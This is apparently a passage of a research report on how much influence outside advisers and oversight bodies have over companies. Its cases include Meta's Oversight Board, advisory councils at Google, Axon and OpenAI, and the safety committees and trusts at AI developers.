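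Companies avoided appointing workforce directors, the option that came with a vote. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the code, commissioned a review of FTSE 350 companies with at least 50 staff. The researchers found only one that had appointed a director from its workforce, which is too few to support a comparison. *Workforce voice in corporate governance* (Williamson, 2021) described progress overall as patchy.

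The panels' effects are harder to establish. In *Workforce engagement lies at the heart of good corporate governance* (2021), the FRC told companies to focus more on the substance of engagement than on the process. It called for proper support for panel members and worker directors, and for a working feedback loop between boards and staff. Unless a panel hears what the board did with its views, it can't tell whether to press an issue further or move on.

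The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) examined whether companies reported the results of engaging with shareholders and stakeholders, including staff. It found some good examples, and the 2024 version of the code puts more emphasis on outcomes. Such reports should help show whether engagement affects decisions, though they may include changes that companies had already planned.

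British companies' reluctance to appoint worker directors doesn't prove that such directors are powerful. Finnish companies did not keep their workforce just below 150 to escape the law on worker representation, and Jäger and Schoefer found no sign that German firms delayed becoming stock corporations to avoid giving up a third of their board seats. Companies that had to accept worker representatives evidently did not find them very burdensome. British boards may simply have preferred the options that least changed how they worked.

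### How far workers resemble outside advisers

Joint membership can probably change some decisions without any formal power, and the Finnish layoffs are the best evidence for this. But in those decisions, managers and workers both had something to gain from better information, since a company that keeps trained workers through a recession may save money later. This research does not show that a seat without a blocking right can get a company to act against what it firmly believes are its interests. Most of the Finnish representatives did not think they could do so, even though they were closer to management than most outside advisers will ever be.

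A vote doesn't necessarily bring influence, because a minority vote gives its holder little more than a chance to speak. A works council's veto over shift times is a stronger right than a third of the seats on a supervisory board, even though the board deals with bigger questions. For a company copying one of these designs, requiring outsiders' agreement for some decisions matters more than giving them a vote.

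Workers also have advantages that outside advisers lack. They can strike, and they see for themselves what happens on the factory floor. The law often protects their representatives from dismissal or retaliation, and the new European directive requires such protection for works council members. If minority seats give workers little influence even with these advantages, they probably wouldn't give outside advisers more.

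Outsiders, however, may gain more from a seat than workers do. Finnish and German workers already had unions, pay agreements and shop-floor representatives, so a seat may have added little to what they could do without it. An outside scientist or campaigner often has no other way to learn what a company is planning, and a place on a joint committee could also let them raise objections that managers had not heard from anyone else. This would help most where managers lack information, and much less where they understand the objection and disagree. Disagreement may be more likely with outsiders, because workers usually want the company to survive and keep employing them, while an outside adviser may be asking it to give up a profitable product.

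## Meta's Oversight Board, which both decides and advises

Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outsiders, can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up on Facebook or Instagram, but it can only advise on the rules that apply to everyone's posts. German works councils have a similar split in their powers, since they can refuse a change in shift times but can't choose which products the company makes. Because the Oversight Board's members both decide and advise at the same company, the board offers a rare chance to compare the influence of a right to decide with that of advice.

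Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved the idea of the board in November 2018, when the company faced fury over the misuse of personal data and over hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The board published its first rulings in January 2021.

### Money, members and cases

Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. It put in $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, according to Shiloni's Hebrew University of Jerusalem dissertation, *The Autonomy of Regulatory Intermediaries* (2022). Another $30 million in 2024 covers the board's costs through 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*. Board members also serve fixed terms. But Meta appointed the trustees who oversee the budget, and it isn't obliged to pay for 2028.

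The board had 21 members in late 2025. They work part-time and keep their main careers as academics, editors or campaigners. Most could therefore afford to lose the position, which gives them less reason to please Meta.

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. A panel of five members questions Meta, reads public comments and drafts a ruling for the full board to approve, usually within 90 days. Meta must then restore or remove the post. In September 2026, for example, the board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

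Rulings like this directly affect very few people. In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. It has since begun reviewing account bans, and its June 2026 decision on one ban raised concerns about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

The board tries to affect users outside a given case through recommendations, which it usually attaches to a ruling. For example, in a decision on two videos of sexual harassment on buses, in India and Brazil, the board found that Meta had been wrong to remove the videos, which users had posted to raise awareness. It also recommended that Meta widen its exception for such posts, as described in NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta In India, Brazil*. Meta may reject a recommendation, but it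 must respond publicly within 60 days. The board also writes longer policy advisory opinions when Meta asks for them.

### Why the two powers are hard to compare

In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, the Oversight Board says Meta has honoured its rulings on individual posts and answered its recommendations. Meta has not carried out all of the recommendations. On the face of it, the power to decide gives a board much more influence than the power to advise.

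The comparison is not a fair test of advice, however, because restoring a post takes Meta almost no work, while a recommendation may require engineers to rebuild a system that billions of people use. Meta gave the board the final say only on decisions that are easy to carry out. It might well have followed most of the rulings on single posts even if they had been only advisory.

Shiloni's count of the early rulings somewhat supports this. The board ruled on 22 cases up to February 2022 and overruled Meta's final decision in 11 of them. In six of the other 11, Meta had already reversed itself after the board picked the case, so 17 posts ended up with a different result from Meta's original decision. Meta may have reversed itself because someone senior looked at the post and noticed an obvious mistake, or because it expected to lose.

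The board's binding power also makes its advice better informed. Each case lets the board question Meta, and the answers sometimes reveal problems far larger than the disputed post. When a whistleblower exposed cross-check, a system that gave high-profile users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts, the board used its access to investigate. Meta admitted that poor governance had let some users escape penalties. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported that it had cut the time it took to resolve 90% of the reviews by 96%.

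Board members have sometimes preferred not to decide. After Meta suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, it asked the board to decide the case. The board replied that the penalty wasn't in Meta's rules and that Meta should work out a proper one itself. It also recommended a policy for crises, which Meta created in August 2022.

### A 74% headline and a 19% result

The annual report contains a table of what had become of the board's recommendations by 18 August 2025:

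| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done or existing practice, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility study | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |
| Total | 315 | 100% |

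The board reports that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74% of 317 recommendations, which would be about 235. The table doesn't quite match this, as its first four rows add up to 243, or 77% of 315.

That discrepancy matters less than the fact that more than half of the 243 favourable cases in the headline figure are either unfinished or lack published proof. Published information shows full implementation of only 19% of the recommendations, or 34% counting partial implementation. The board went further in its five-year report, writing that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations. That could be true only if Meta had finished nearly all the work in progress within four months.

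The 47 recommendations that Meta reported without proof are especially hard to interpret because they mix changes Meta says it made with things it was already doing. Shiloni found that Meta described 14 of 119 recommendations (12%) as work it already did.

The board has at least tried to check Meta's account. In its first year it recorded only whether Meta had agreed to a recommendation. It then hired a team to ask for evidence, such as internal documents or screenshots of a new notification. Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, in *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 article in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, describe the method. They work for the board, so they aren't independent, but they are frank about the difficulties. Their figures and Shiloni's allow a comparison over time:

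| Status | October 2022 | December 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly implemented, with proof | 21% | 27% | 34% |
| Reported without proof, or existing practice | 23% | 19% | 15% |
| In progress | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| Declined, omitted or reframed | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Recommendations issued | 118 | 242 | 315 |

The share of recommendations with proof that Meta acted on them has risen steadily, partly because Meta has had longer to act on the older ones and partly because the board has become better at getting evidence. But Meta has not become less likely to refuse recommendations, and the number it omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26 between the last two annual reports.

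By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In the appendix Meta marks 21 entries as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as needing no further updates. Meta may mark a recommendation complete when it has merely stopped working on it. For example, the board had asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older tool, access to its new data library within three weeks. The board would count this as done once Meta supplied a list of those researchers and showed that at least 75% had received access on time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy. It described its improved application process and marked the recommendation complete.

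### Which recommendations Meta follows

Meta may accept so many recommendations because most of them ask for little. Shiloni divided the early ones into 95 separate requests and sorted them by how much money, staff time or control Meta would have to give up:

| Burden on Meta | Example | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Restore guidance that Meta had misplaced | 11 |
| Modest | Tell users which rule they broke | 44 |
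| Significant | Study how accurate reviewers are | 23 |
| Very significant | Let outsiders examine Meta for bias | 17 |

The two lightest groups of requests make up 58% of the total. Shiloni points out that many small changes could add up to a large one, and that some of the heaviest requests succeeded. For instance, Meta commissioned an outside report on how it had treated Israeli and Palestinian posts.

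Shiloni also tested whether outside pressure explained Meta's answers. If Meta accepts recommendations to avoid bad publicity, it should accept more of them when the press is hostile. Shiloni measured the tone of four news organisations' coverage of Meta in the 30 days before each answer, along with the company's share price. Neither had a statistically significant relationship with Meta's answers. But the test covered only 105 answers, 18 of them refusals, so it could easily have missed a real effect. General coverage of Meta is also a poor guide to how much trouble a particular refusal would cause.

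Shiloni gives more credit to the board's own conduct, such as its professionalism and willingness to stand up to Meta. At an early online training session, members noticed silent participants from the company and refused to continue until they left. This explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on interviews with people from the board, who had a strong incentive to believe it.

The type of change also seems to matter. Shiffman and colleagues found that changes to the wording of Meta's rules made up 51% of the recommendations with proof of full or partial implementation, but 28% of those in progress. Changes to enforcement made up 29% and 47%, respectively. Anyone can check new wording because it is public, but changing enforcement usually takes several engineering teams, and checking whether it improved requires Meta's internal data.

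Meta can answer a recommendation without doing what the board wanted, as it did with one enforcement request. Meta had wrongly removed a post of Indigenous art about the abuse of children at Canadian residential schools. The board asked it to test how accurately reviewers handled artistic posts about human rights violations. Thirteen months later, Meta supplied a general measure of its accuracy on hate speech, which it called very high. The measure did not show how accurately reviewers handled posts by Indigenous artists. Shiffman and colleagues concluded that Meta had declined to make the effort for such a small community.

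Talking to managers has helped with simpler misunderstandings. In 2021 the board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the pandemic, but Meta's reply covered only COVID-19 misinformation. They had communicated only in writing, and a later conversation cleared up the confusion. The board now offers to explain its recommendations, limits each one to a single change and states how it will judge success. Its members also meet senior Meta staff in an Implementation Working Group, and Meta says the group's guidance can lead it to revise a commitment.

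This working group is the board's closest equivalent to a joint committee, and it resembles the task forces in which the whale panel's scientists worked with oil company staff. It has probably made Meta's answers more relevant. It is harder to say whether it has made Meta do more, because members who learn what managers consider feasible may stop asking for anything else.

### Measured effects on users

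The board has better evidence of results than most advisory bodies, and its evidence on the Arabic word "shaheed" is among the most detailed. Meta's rules led it to remove more content for this word, loosely translated as "martyr", than for any other. Meta treated the word as praise whenever someone used it to refer to a person the company had designated as dangerous. The board objected that the word has many other uses, and Meta relaxed the rule in 2024.

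The board's staff then counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. The sample had 31,498 posts, but there was no comparison group. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, which might have led more people to use the word whatever Meta's rule was. Comparing it with similar words that Meta had never restricted would have helped to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the killings.

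Another figure, a rise of nearly 30% in Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan, is much weaker evidence. The board had persuaded Meta to allow the slogan, which literally means "death to Khamenei" but which protesters use to mean "down with Khamenei". Shiffman and colleagues found the rise afterwards, but their sample contained only about 100 posts, and they inferred that Meta had restored 18. They found no significant change on Facebook. In its five-year report, the board gave the Instagram figure but left out the Facebook result.

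After the board criticised Meta's software for removing posts about breast cancer symptoms, Meta improved it and reported that the software had sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers in 30 days instead of removing them automatically. Meta would not say how many posts about breast cancer it had removed in total, so the board couldn't tell how much of the problem the change had solved.

Meta also began labelling AI-made images and videos after the board recommended it, and over 29 days in October 2024 Facebook users viewed more than 360 million pieces of labelled content. A recommendation can therefore reach many people, but Meta might have introduced labels anyway, since governments were also calling for them. There is a stronger case that the board influenced Meta on obscure matters such as "shaheed", where few others with comparable access were pressing the company to change.

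### The January 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced the largest change to Meta's content policy since the board began work. Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. Meta also dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill or women "household objects or property", and stopped scanning for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

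Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* points out that Meta did not consult the board beforehand. Zuckerberg justified the changes by saying that Meta had been making too many mistakes and censoring too much. The board had complained about wrongful removals for years, so its criticism may have helped his case, but nothing suggests that its members wanted these changes. In April 2025 the board said that Meta had acted hastily, and it made 17 recommendations related to the overhaul.

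In Hansen and Spitzeck's terms, the board decides operational questions, advises on managerial ones and had no say in this strategic one. The implementation table can't show that kind of failure because it has no row for recommendations the board never had a chance to make, or for changes Meta makes and later reverses.

Meta had already kept a high-stakes question from the board in 2022, when it asked for an opinion on its policies during Russia's war in Ukraine and then withdrew the request, citing safety. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* objected that Russia had been threatening technology companies' employees for months before Meta asked. Critics had always feared that Meta would take such decisions back once the stakes were high enough.

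Meta did consult the board on what followed the overhaul. In November 2025 it asked which factors should lead it to leave a country out when it expanded Community Notes abroad (Oversight Board, *Board to Review Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, 2025). It did not ask whether to expand the program at all. In March 2026 the board advised Meta to exclude or be very careful with repressive countries, those in armed conflict and those approaching major elections. It also doubted that the notes could do what Meta intended, because they appear late and few users see them. The board did not tell Meta to stop, as Jahangir observed in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (2026).

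Meta agreed to implement the first recommendation in part, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*. That September it announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, aiming to replace professional fact-checkers there (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)). The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the decision to test first, as they had advised. But they were still waiting for a report on how Meta would assess the risks in each country, and said that some of the 16 had the problems they had warned about. They urged Meta to keep its fact-checkers, partly because the people who write notes often rely on them.

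The board may have made the expansion more cautious without affecting whether it happened. Meta might also have been cautious without the board, since it had told the board that the system was at an early stage and that it had little data from the United States.

### The legal critique and the board's answer

The overhaul gave the board's critics new arguments. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group, said the board's members should resign because Meta had "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" them, according to Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025). Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said Meta's moderation had got worse since the board began. In Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, Penfrat argued that real oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms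 work.

Legal scholars have a different complaint, that the board looks like a court but lacks a court's authority. Douek's *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2024) credits the board with meaningful independence and real reforms. But Meta set the board up voluntarily, and Douek's *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* stresses that it has power over Meta only as far and as long as Meta allows. A government, by contrast, usually can't abolish a court that rules against it. Shiloni is more optimistic about the board but also accepts that its independence depends on Meta's good will.

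Other scholars object to the board judging Meta by international human rights law, which countries wrote mainly to restrain governments. Brenda Dvoskin, whose work Shiloni reviews, argues that relying on that law makes debatable choices look objective and leaves them to experts, when civil society should have a larger role.

The board answers the second objection by saying that it needs a common standard for users worldwide, and that human rights law provides tests it can apply consistently. It concedes that extending duties written for governments to a company takes "interpretation and imagination".

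To defend its independence, the board points to the trust, its members' fixed terms and Meta's record of obeying its rulings. It argues that even a rejected recommendation can draw attention to a problem and lead to a remedy later. It also says that no other outside body has comparable access to Meta. But in December 2025 it admitted that it had been frustrated, that it had sometimes not had the impact it hoped for, and that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. The board had also hoped that other social media companies would accept similar oversight, but none has so far.

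## What happened when advisers to AI companies objected

Companies that build or sell AI have rarely given outside advisers the protected funding or public responses that Meta's Oversight Board gets. Public disputes over advisers at Google, Axon and OpenAI show what each company did when someone objected.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as face recognition and fairness. Most members were academics, but the council also included the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Google planned four council meetings that year.

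The objections came from Google's own staff. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James over past statements about transgender people and immigrants, and one of the academics withdrew. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had not yet met, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The members had seen nothing confidential and given no advice, so nobody can tell whether Google would have listened to them. But the episode shows that employees without a seat on the council could get it closed. Google would have angered its staff by keeping James, or conservatives by removing her. Closing the council avoided that choice and had little effect on the company, because none of its work depended on the council.

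### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon makes Tasers and is the main American supplier of police body cameras. The ethics board it set up in 2018 had much better working conditions than Google's council. Axon committed to operating principles that included consulting the board early. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University, staffed the board and largely set its agenda. In its first report, the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) said that Axon had never refused it information.

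Axon's board was advisory, but its meetings looked a lot like those of a joint committee. The company's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly took part, as did staff responsible for AI and privacy. Axon employees also joined the board's subcommittee on face recognition. Board members found, as supporters of joint committees would expect, that they needed to hear about a product before Axon designed it.

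In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face matching on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board objected because the software made too many mistakes in real conditions, and made more of them with women, young people and people of colour.

Axon gave up fairly little by agreeing with its board. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and Smith had already called the technology's accuracy too low in August 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. The company also promised only to hold back for the time being, and it kept doing research. But Smith said afterwards that without the board, Axon might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong. His statement is some evidence of the board's influence, because managers rarely say what they would have done without their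 advisers, but it also made Axon look good for having set up the board.

Axon's withdrawal of a new software tool for collecting data from social media is less famous, but it may be better evidence of influence because the company had already built the tool. Members of its advisory board later wrote that they had seen their influence in that decision.

### The Taser drone

Axon's advisory board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against it. Axon had offered safeguards, but the majority thought some police forces don't enforce their own rules, according to the Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways*. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible trial would need.

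Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days later, Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. The board had never discussed this use. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said he "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board.

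Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had always understood that they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they could not accept that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. Smith, the chief executive, had sat in the board's meetings for years, but that access to him was evidently not enough to stop him from bypassing the board.

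Axon halted the project, but it isn't clear that the resignations were the reason. Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, reports that the halt came after the resignations. The journalist Al-Sibai describes members resigning even though Axon was already withdrawing the plan. The announcement had drawn wide criticism by then, so Axon may have been responding to that as well.

The halt was also temporary. Axon told shareholders that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked. In 2023 it described putting such weapons on robots as an early concept and bought a Belgian drone maker. Quartr's *Axon Enterprise (AXON) TD Cowen's 54th Annual Technology, Media & Telecom Conference*, a summary of a 2026 investor event, still lists Taser drones among Axon's ideas.

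Resigning probably helped to delay the drone, but members could do it only once. In September 2022 Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents. Management is more involved in the council than it was in the previous board, and outsiders can see much less of the council's work. A year later The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon declined to make members available for interview.

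Smith told police leaders in October 2026 that the council's advice had not always been easy to hear. Axon would rather talk to people early "so we understand what their concerns are going to be", according to Police1's *Axon CEO Rick Smith urges police leaders to help shape the future* (2026). A company might say this whether it changed its products in response or only wanted to prepare for criticism.

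### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

In December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on the body cameras of about 50 officers. The software looked for 7,065 people on two watch lists, or roughly one for every 140 residents. Officers did not learn of possible matches during the trial, because trained staff reviewed them later.

The 2019 advice had been conditional, so a trial six years later does not automatically go against it. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argues that the technology has become much more accurate and that Axon has to test it in real conditions. The trial fits some of the board's advice better than the rest:

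| What the board wanted in 2019 | What Axon and the police did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith said accuracy had improved; Friedman was still asking Axon to disclose its tests |
| Equal accuracy for all groups | Axon said distance, lighting and angle can still affect darker-skinned people more |
| Fewer false matches when police are looking for suspects | Axon set the software to avoid them, even if it misses some people |
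| Cameras that don't keep images of everyone they scan | Axon said the system immediately discards faces that don't resemble anyone on the list |
| Open, democratic debate before police adopt it | The police commission reviewed the trial in September; the public heard on 2 December |
| Evidence of benefits first | The trial is supposed to provide it |

Axon therefore followed the board's preferences on how the software should work more closely than its preferences on who should decide whether to use it. The board's advice might have had a lasting effect, or Axon's engineers might have made the same choices anyway to avoid embarrassing mistakes. Smith says the new council contributed insights but does not say what they were.

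In the Associated Press's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, Friedman said Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day the police announced the trial, and was still reviewing it in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). A fault had also stopped the face matching for a week. The police are expected to report on the trial before taking any further action, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

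Six and a half years passed between the board's advice and the trial, but Axon would probably have waited for some of that time anyway. Motorola Solutions, its closest competitor, says it has also kept live face recognition off its body cameras, and the Associated Press attributes the industry's restraint partly to civil liberties campaigners and a wider debate about racial injustice.

### OpenAI's well-being council

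OpenAI's advisers had fewer formal protections than Axon's board. In September 2025, OpenAI said a council of experts would advise on product, research and policy decisions, while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make" (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). On 14 October it named the members, who were specialists in subjects such as child development, mental health and how people interact with computers (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). In that announcement, OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but did not promise to publish or answer the council's advice. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the council could not delay a release.

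Some of the members had already advised OpenAI informally about parental controls. They helped the company choose which controls to build first, and OpenAI credits them with shaping the tone of the messages that tell parents when a teenager may be in distress. This work was useful, but OpenAI had already decided to build the controls.

The erotic mode was different because the members didn't want OpenAI to build it. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Altman hadn't warned OpenAI's staff either, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

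Council members expressed strong reservations, and OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway. When they met company representatives in January 2026, they were furious and unanimously opposed, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access the X-rated chats. One member, referring to users who had taken their own lives after forming an intense bond with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". These details come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder describes a vote, but the Journal's story mentions only unanimous opposition.

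OpenAI had reasons for disagreeing with its advisers. Altman wanted to treat adults like adults and had suggested that allowing erotica in ChatGPT would bring growth and revenue. Some staff worried that banning it followed the same logic as older bans on discussing gay and transgender people. The company planned to allow only text, to train ChatGPT not to encourage exclusive relationships, and to monitor the long-term effects.

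OpenAI probably already knew most of what the council warned it about. Its own staff had written about compulsive use, emotional overreliance and users drifting towards more extreme material. The members could still have tried to make it harder for OpenAI to refuse, but a complaint in a private meeting puts little pressure on a company.

OpenAI kept working on the feature. In early March it postponed it again, saying that other products had priority but that it still intended to release it. Later that month the company shelved it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times.

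### Why OpenAI shelved it

The advisers got the result they wanted, but so did several other groups. Each possible cause would lead us to expect the change at a different time:

| Main cause | When the change should have come | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' objections | Soon after the January meeting | Work continued for weeks |
| Staff concerns | At almost any time, since employees had worried about erotica since 2021 | Similar ideas had faded away in 2024, but this one went ahead |
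| Investors' doubts | Once the risks to OpenAI's reputation looked larger than the revenue | OpenAI shelved the plan after a scandal over sexual images made by a rival's chatbot |
| The age check and other technical problems | In repeated postponements until engineers fixed them | OpenAI postponed twice, then stopped setting dates |
| A change of strategy | At the same time as cuts to unrelated products | OpenAI announced the end of its video generator, Sora, in the same week |

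Technical problems are the best explanation for the early delays. OpenAI had missed its December date before the January meeting. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The system for estimating users' ages at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so this error rate would let through about 12 million of them.

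The age check could also help explain why OpenAI stopped setting dates. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* put the error rate above 10% in late March, and OpenAI said this was normal for the industry. Reducing misclassified minors to 100,000 would require an error rate of 0.1%. If the company saw no way to get near that, a longer delay would not have helped. But OpenAI had known about the problem for some time, so this doesn't explain why it gave up that particular week.

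OpenAI's change of strategy best fits the timing of its decision to drop the erotic mode. The company said it wanted to concentrate on tools such as coding assistants and drop "side quests", which included both the erotic mode and Sora, its video generator. The council's warning about emotional dependence gave OpenAI no reason to close Sora. Investors' doubts fit the timing almost as well, but they are hard to separate from the strategy because investors also wanted OpenAI to focus on products for businesses. Some had asked why it would risk its reputation for a feature with "relatively small upside". OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that week it told investors that the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

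It is harder to tell when staff objected. One senior employee left over the feature, and others doubted that it had anything to do with OpenAI's mission. In 2024, some employees and executives suggested a range of pornographic products, but others objected and OpenAI did not pursue the ideas. So staff could help stop such a plan, but in 2025 Altman publicly announced one before they had a chance to.

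The timing of OpenAI's decision supports the advisers' influence less than it supports other explanations, but the company's stated reason matches their concerns fairly well. OpenAI said it would carry out long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, and the council had warned about exactly these issues. But OpenAI's employees had raised the same worry, and promising research is a convenient way to end an embarrassing project.

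The council may have had more effect once its complaint leaked. In January its members objected in private, and OpenAI continued with the plan. In March the Journal published the warning, other outlets repeated the "suicide coach" phrase in their headlines, and OpenAI dropped the plan before the end of the month. The coverage gave investors worried about the company's reputation another reason to object. Only dated messages between OpenAI and its investors would show whether the story mattered to them, and nobody has published any.

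OpenAI would probably have shelved the erotic mode in March 2026 without the council. If so, the council had little influence on the decision, even if its members were right.

The decision could also be reversed, because OpenAI said only that it wanted more research first. No launch appears to have followed by early December 2026. In August, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on sexual content (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). It applies to users OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17, so it still depends on the company getting their ages right.

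### Disputes that became public

Some councils at AI companies are unlikely to have this kind of dispute because the companies set them up for another purpose. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members include former senators and former defence and intelligence officials. Its job includes helping Anthropic identify and develop "high-impact applications", according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. Reuters reported that the company wanted closer ties with Washington. The council's members may well raise safety concerns, but it is not an external safety board. Even if Anthropic followed all of its advice on where governments could use AI, that would be almost no evidence of whether the company would follow advice to hold something back.

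Like other well-known failures, the disputes at Google, Axon and OpenAI show what can happen, but not how often companies follow their advisers. A company can continue with a product that its advisers unanimously oppose, and a chief executive who has worked with a board for four years can announce a weapon without consulting it. A company can also publicly accept its advisers' refusal, as Axon did on face recognition, at least when it has no product to give up.

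Some successes may also have stayed secret. If Axon decided not to produce a technology, its board had to keep information about it confidential, so members who talked the company out of a product generally couldn't say so.

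## AI oversight bodies with decision rights or inside access

The advisers at Google, Axon and OpenAI could object to a product but could not stop it. Some other bodies at AI developers have more power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. In autumn 2026 both companies also agreed to let in embedded evaluators, researchers from other organisations who work inside the company and publish their findings on the safety of its models.

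| Body | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can stop | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety and security work across OpenAI, though how much reaches it is unclear | Has published little | Model releases | The nonprofit's board picks the members, but agreements with two states require the committee |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Little is public; the directors it elects see what the board sees | Has published little | Nothing directly | Its power has no end date, but the terms allow amendments |
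| METR's team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its findings, minus narrow redactions | Nothing | Presumably Anthropic, which let the team in voluntarily |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Material agreed for each assessment | Their findings, minus confidential material | Nothing | OpenAI, at the latest by not renewing the agreements |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

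OpenAI's safety committee began as an advisory body that made recommendations to the full board of directors. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. Altman left the committee that September, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024).

Its current position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reviews individually.

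Under those terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Two state governments have an interest in enforcing these terms.

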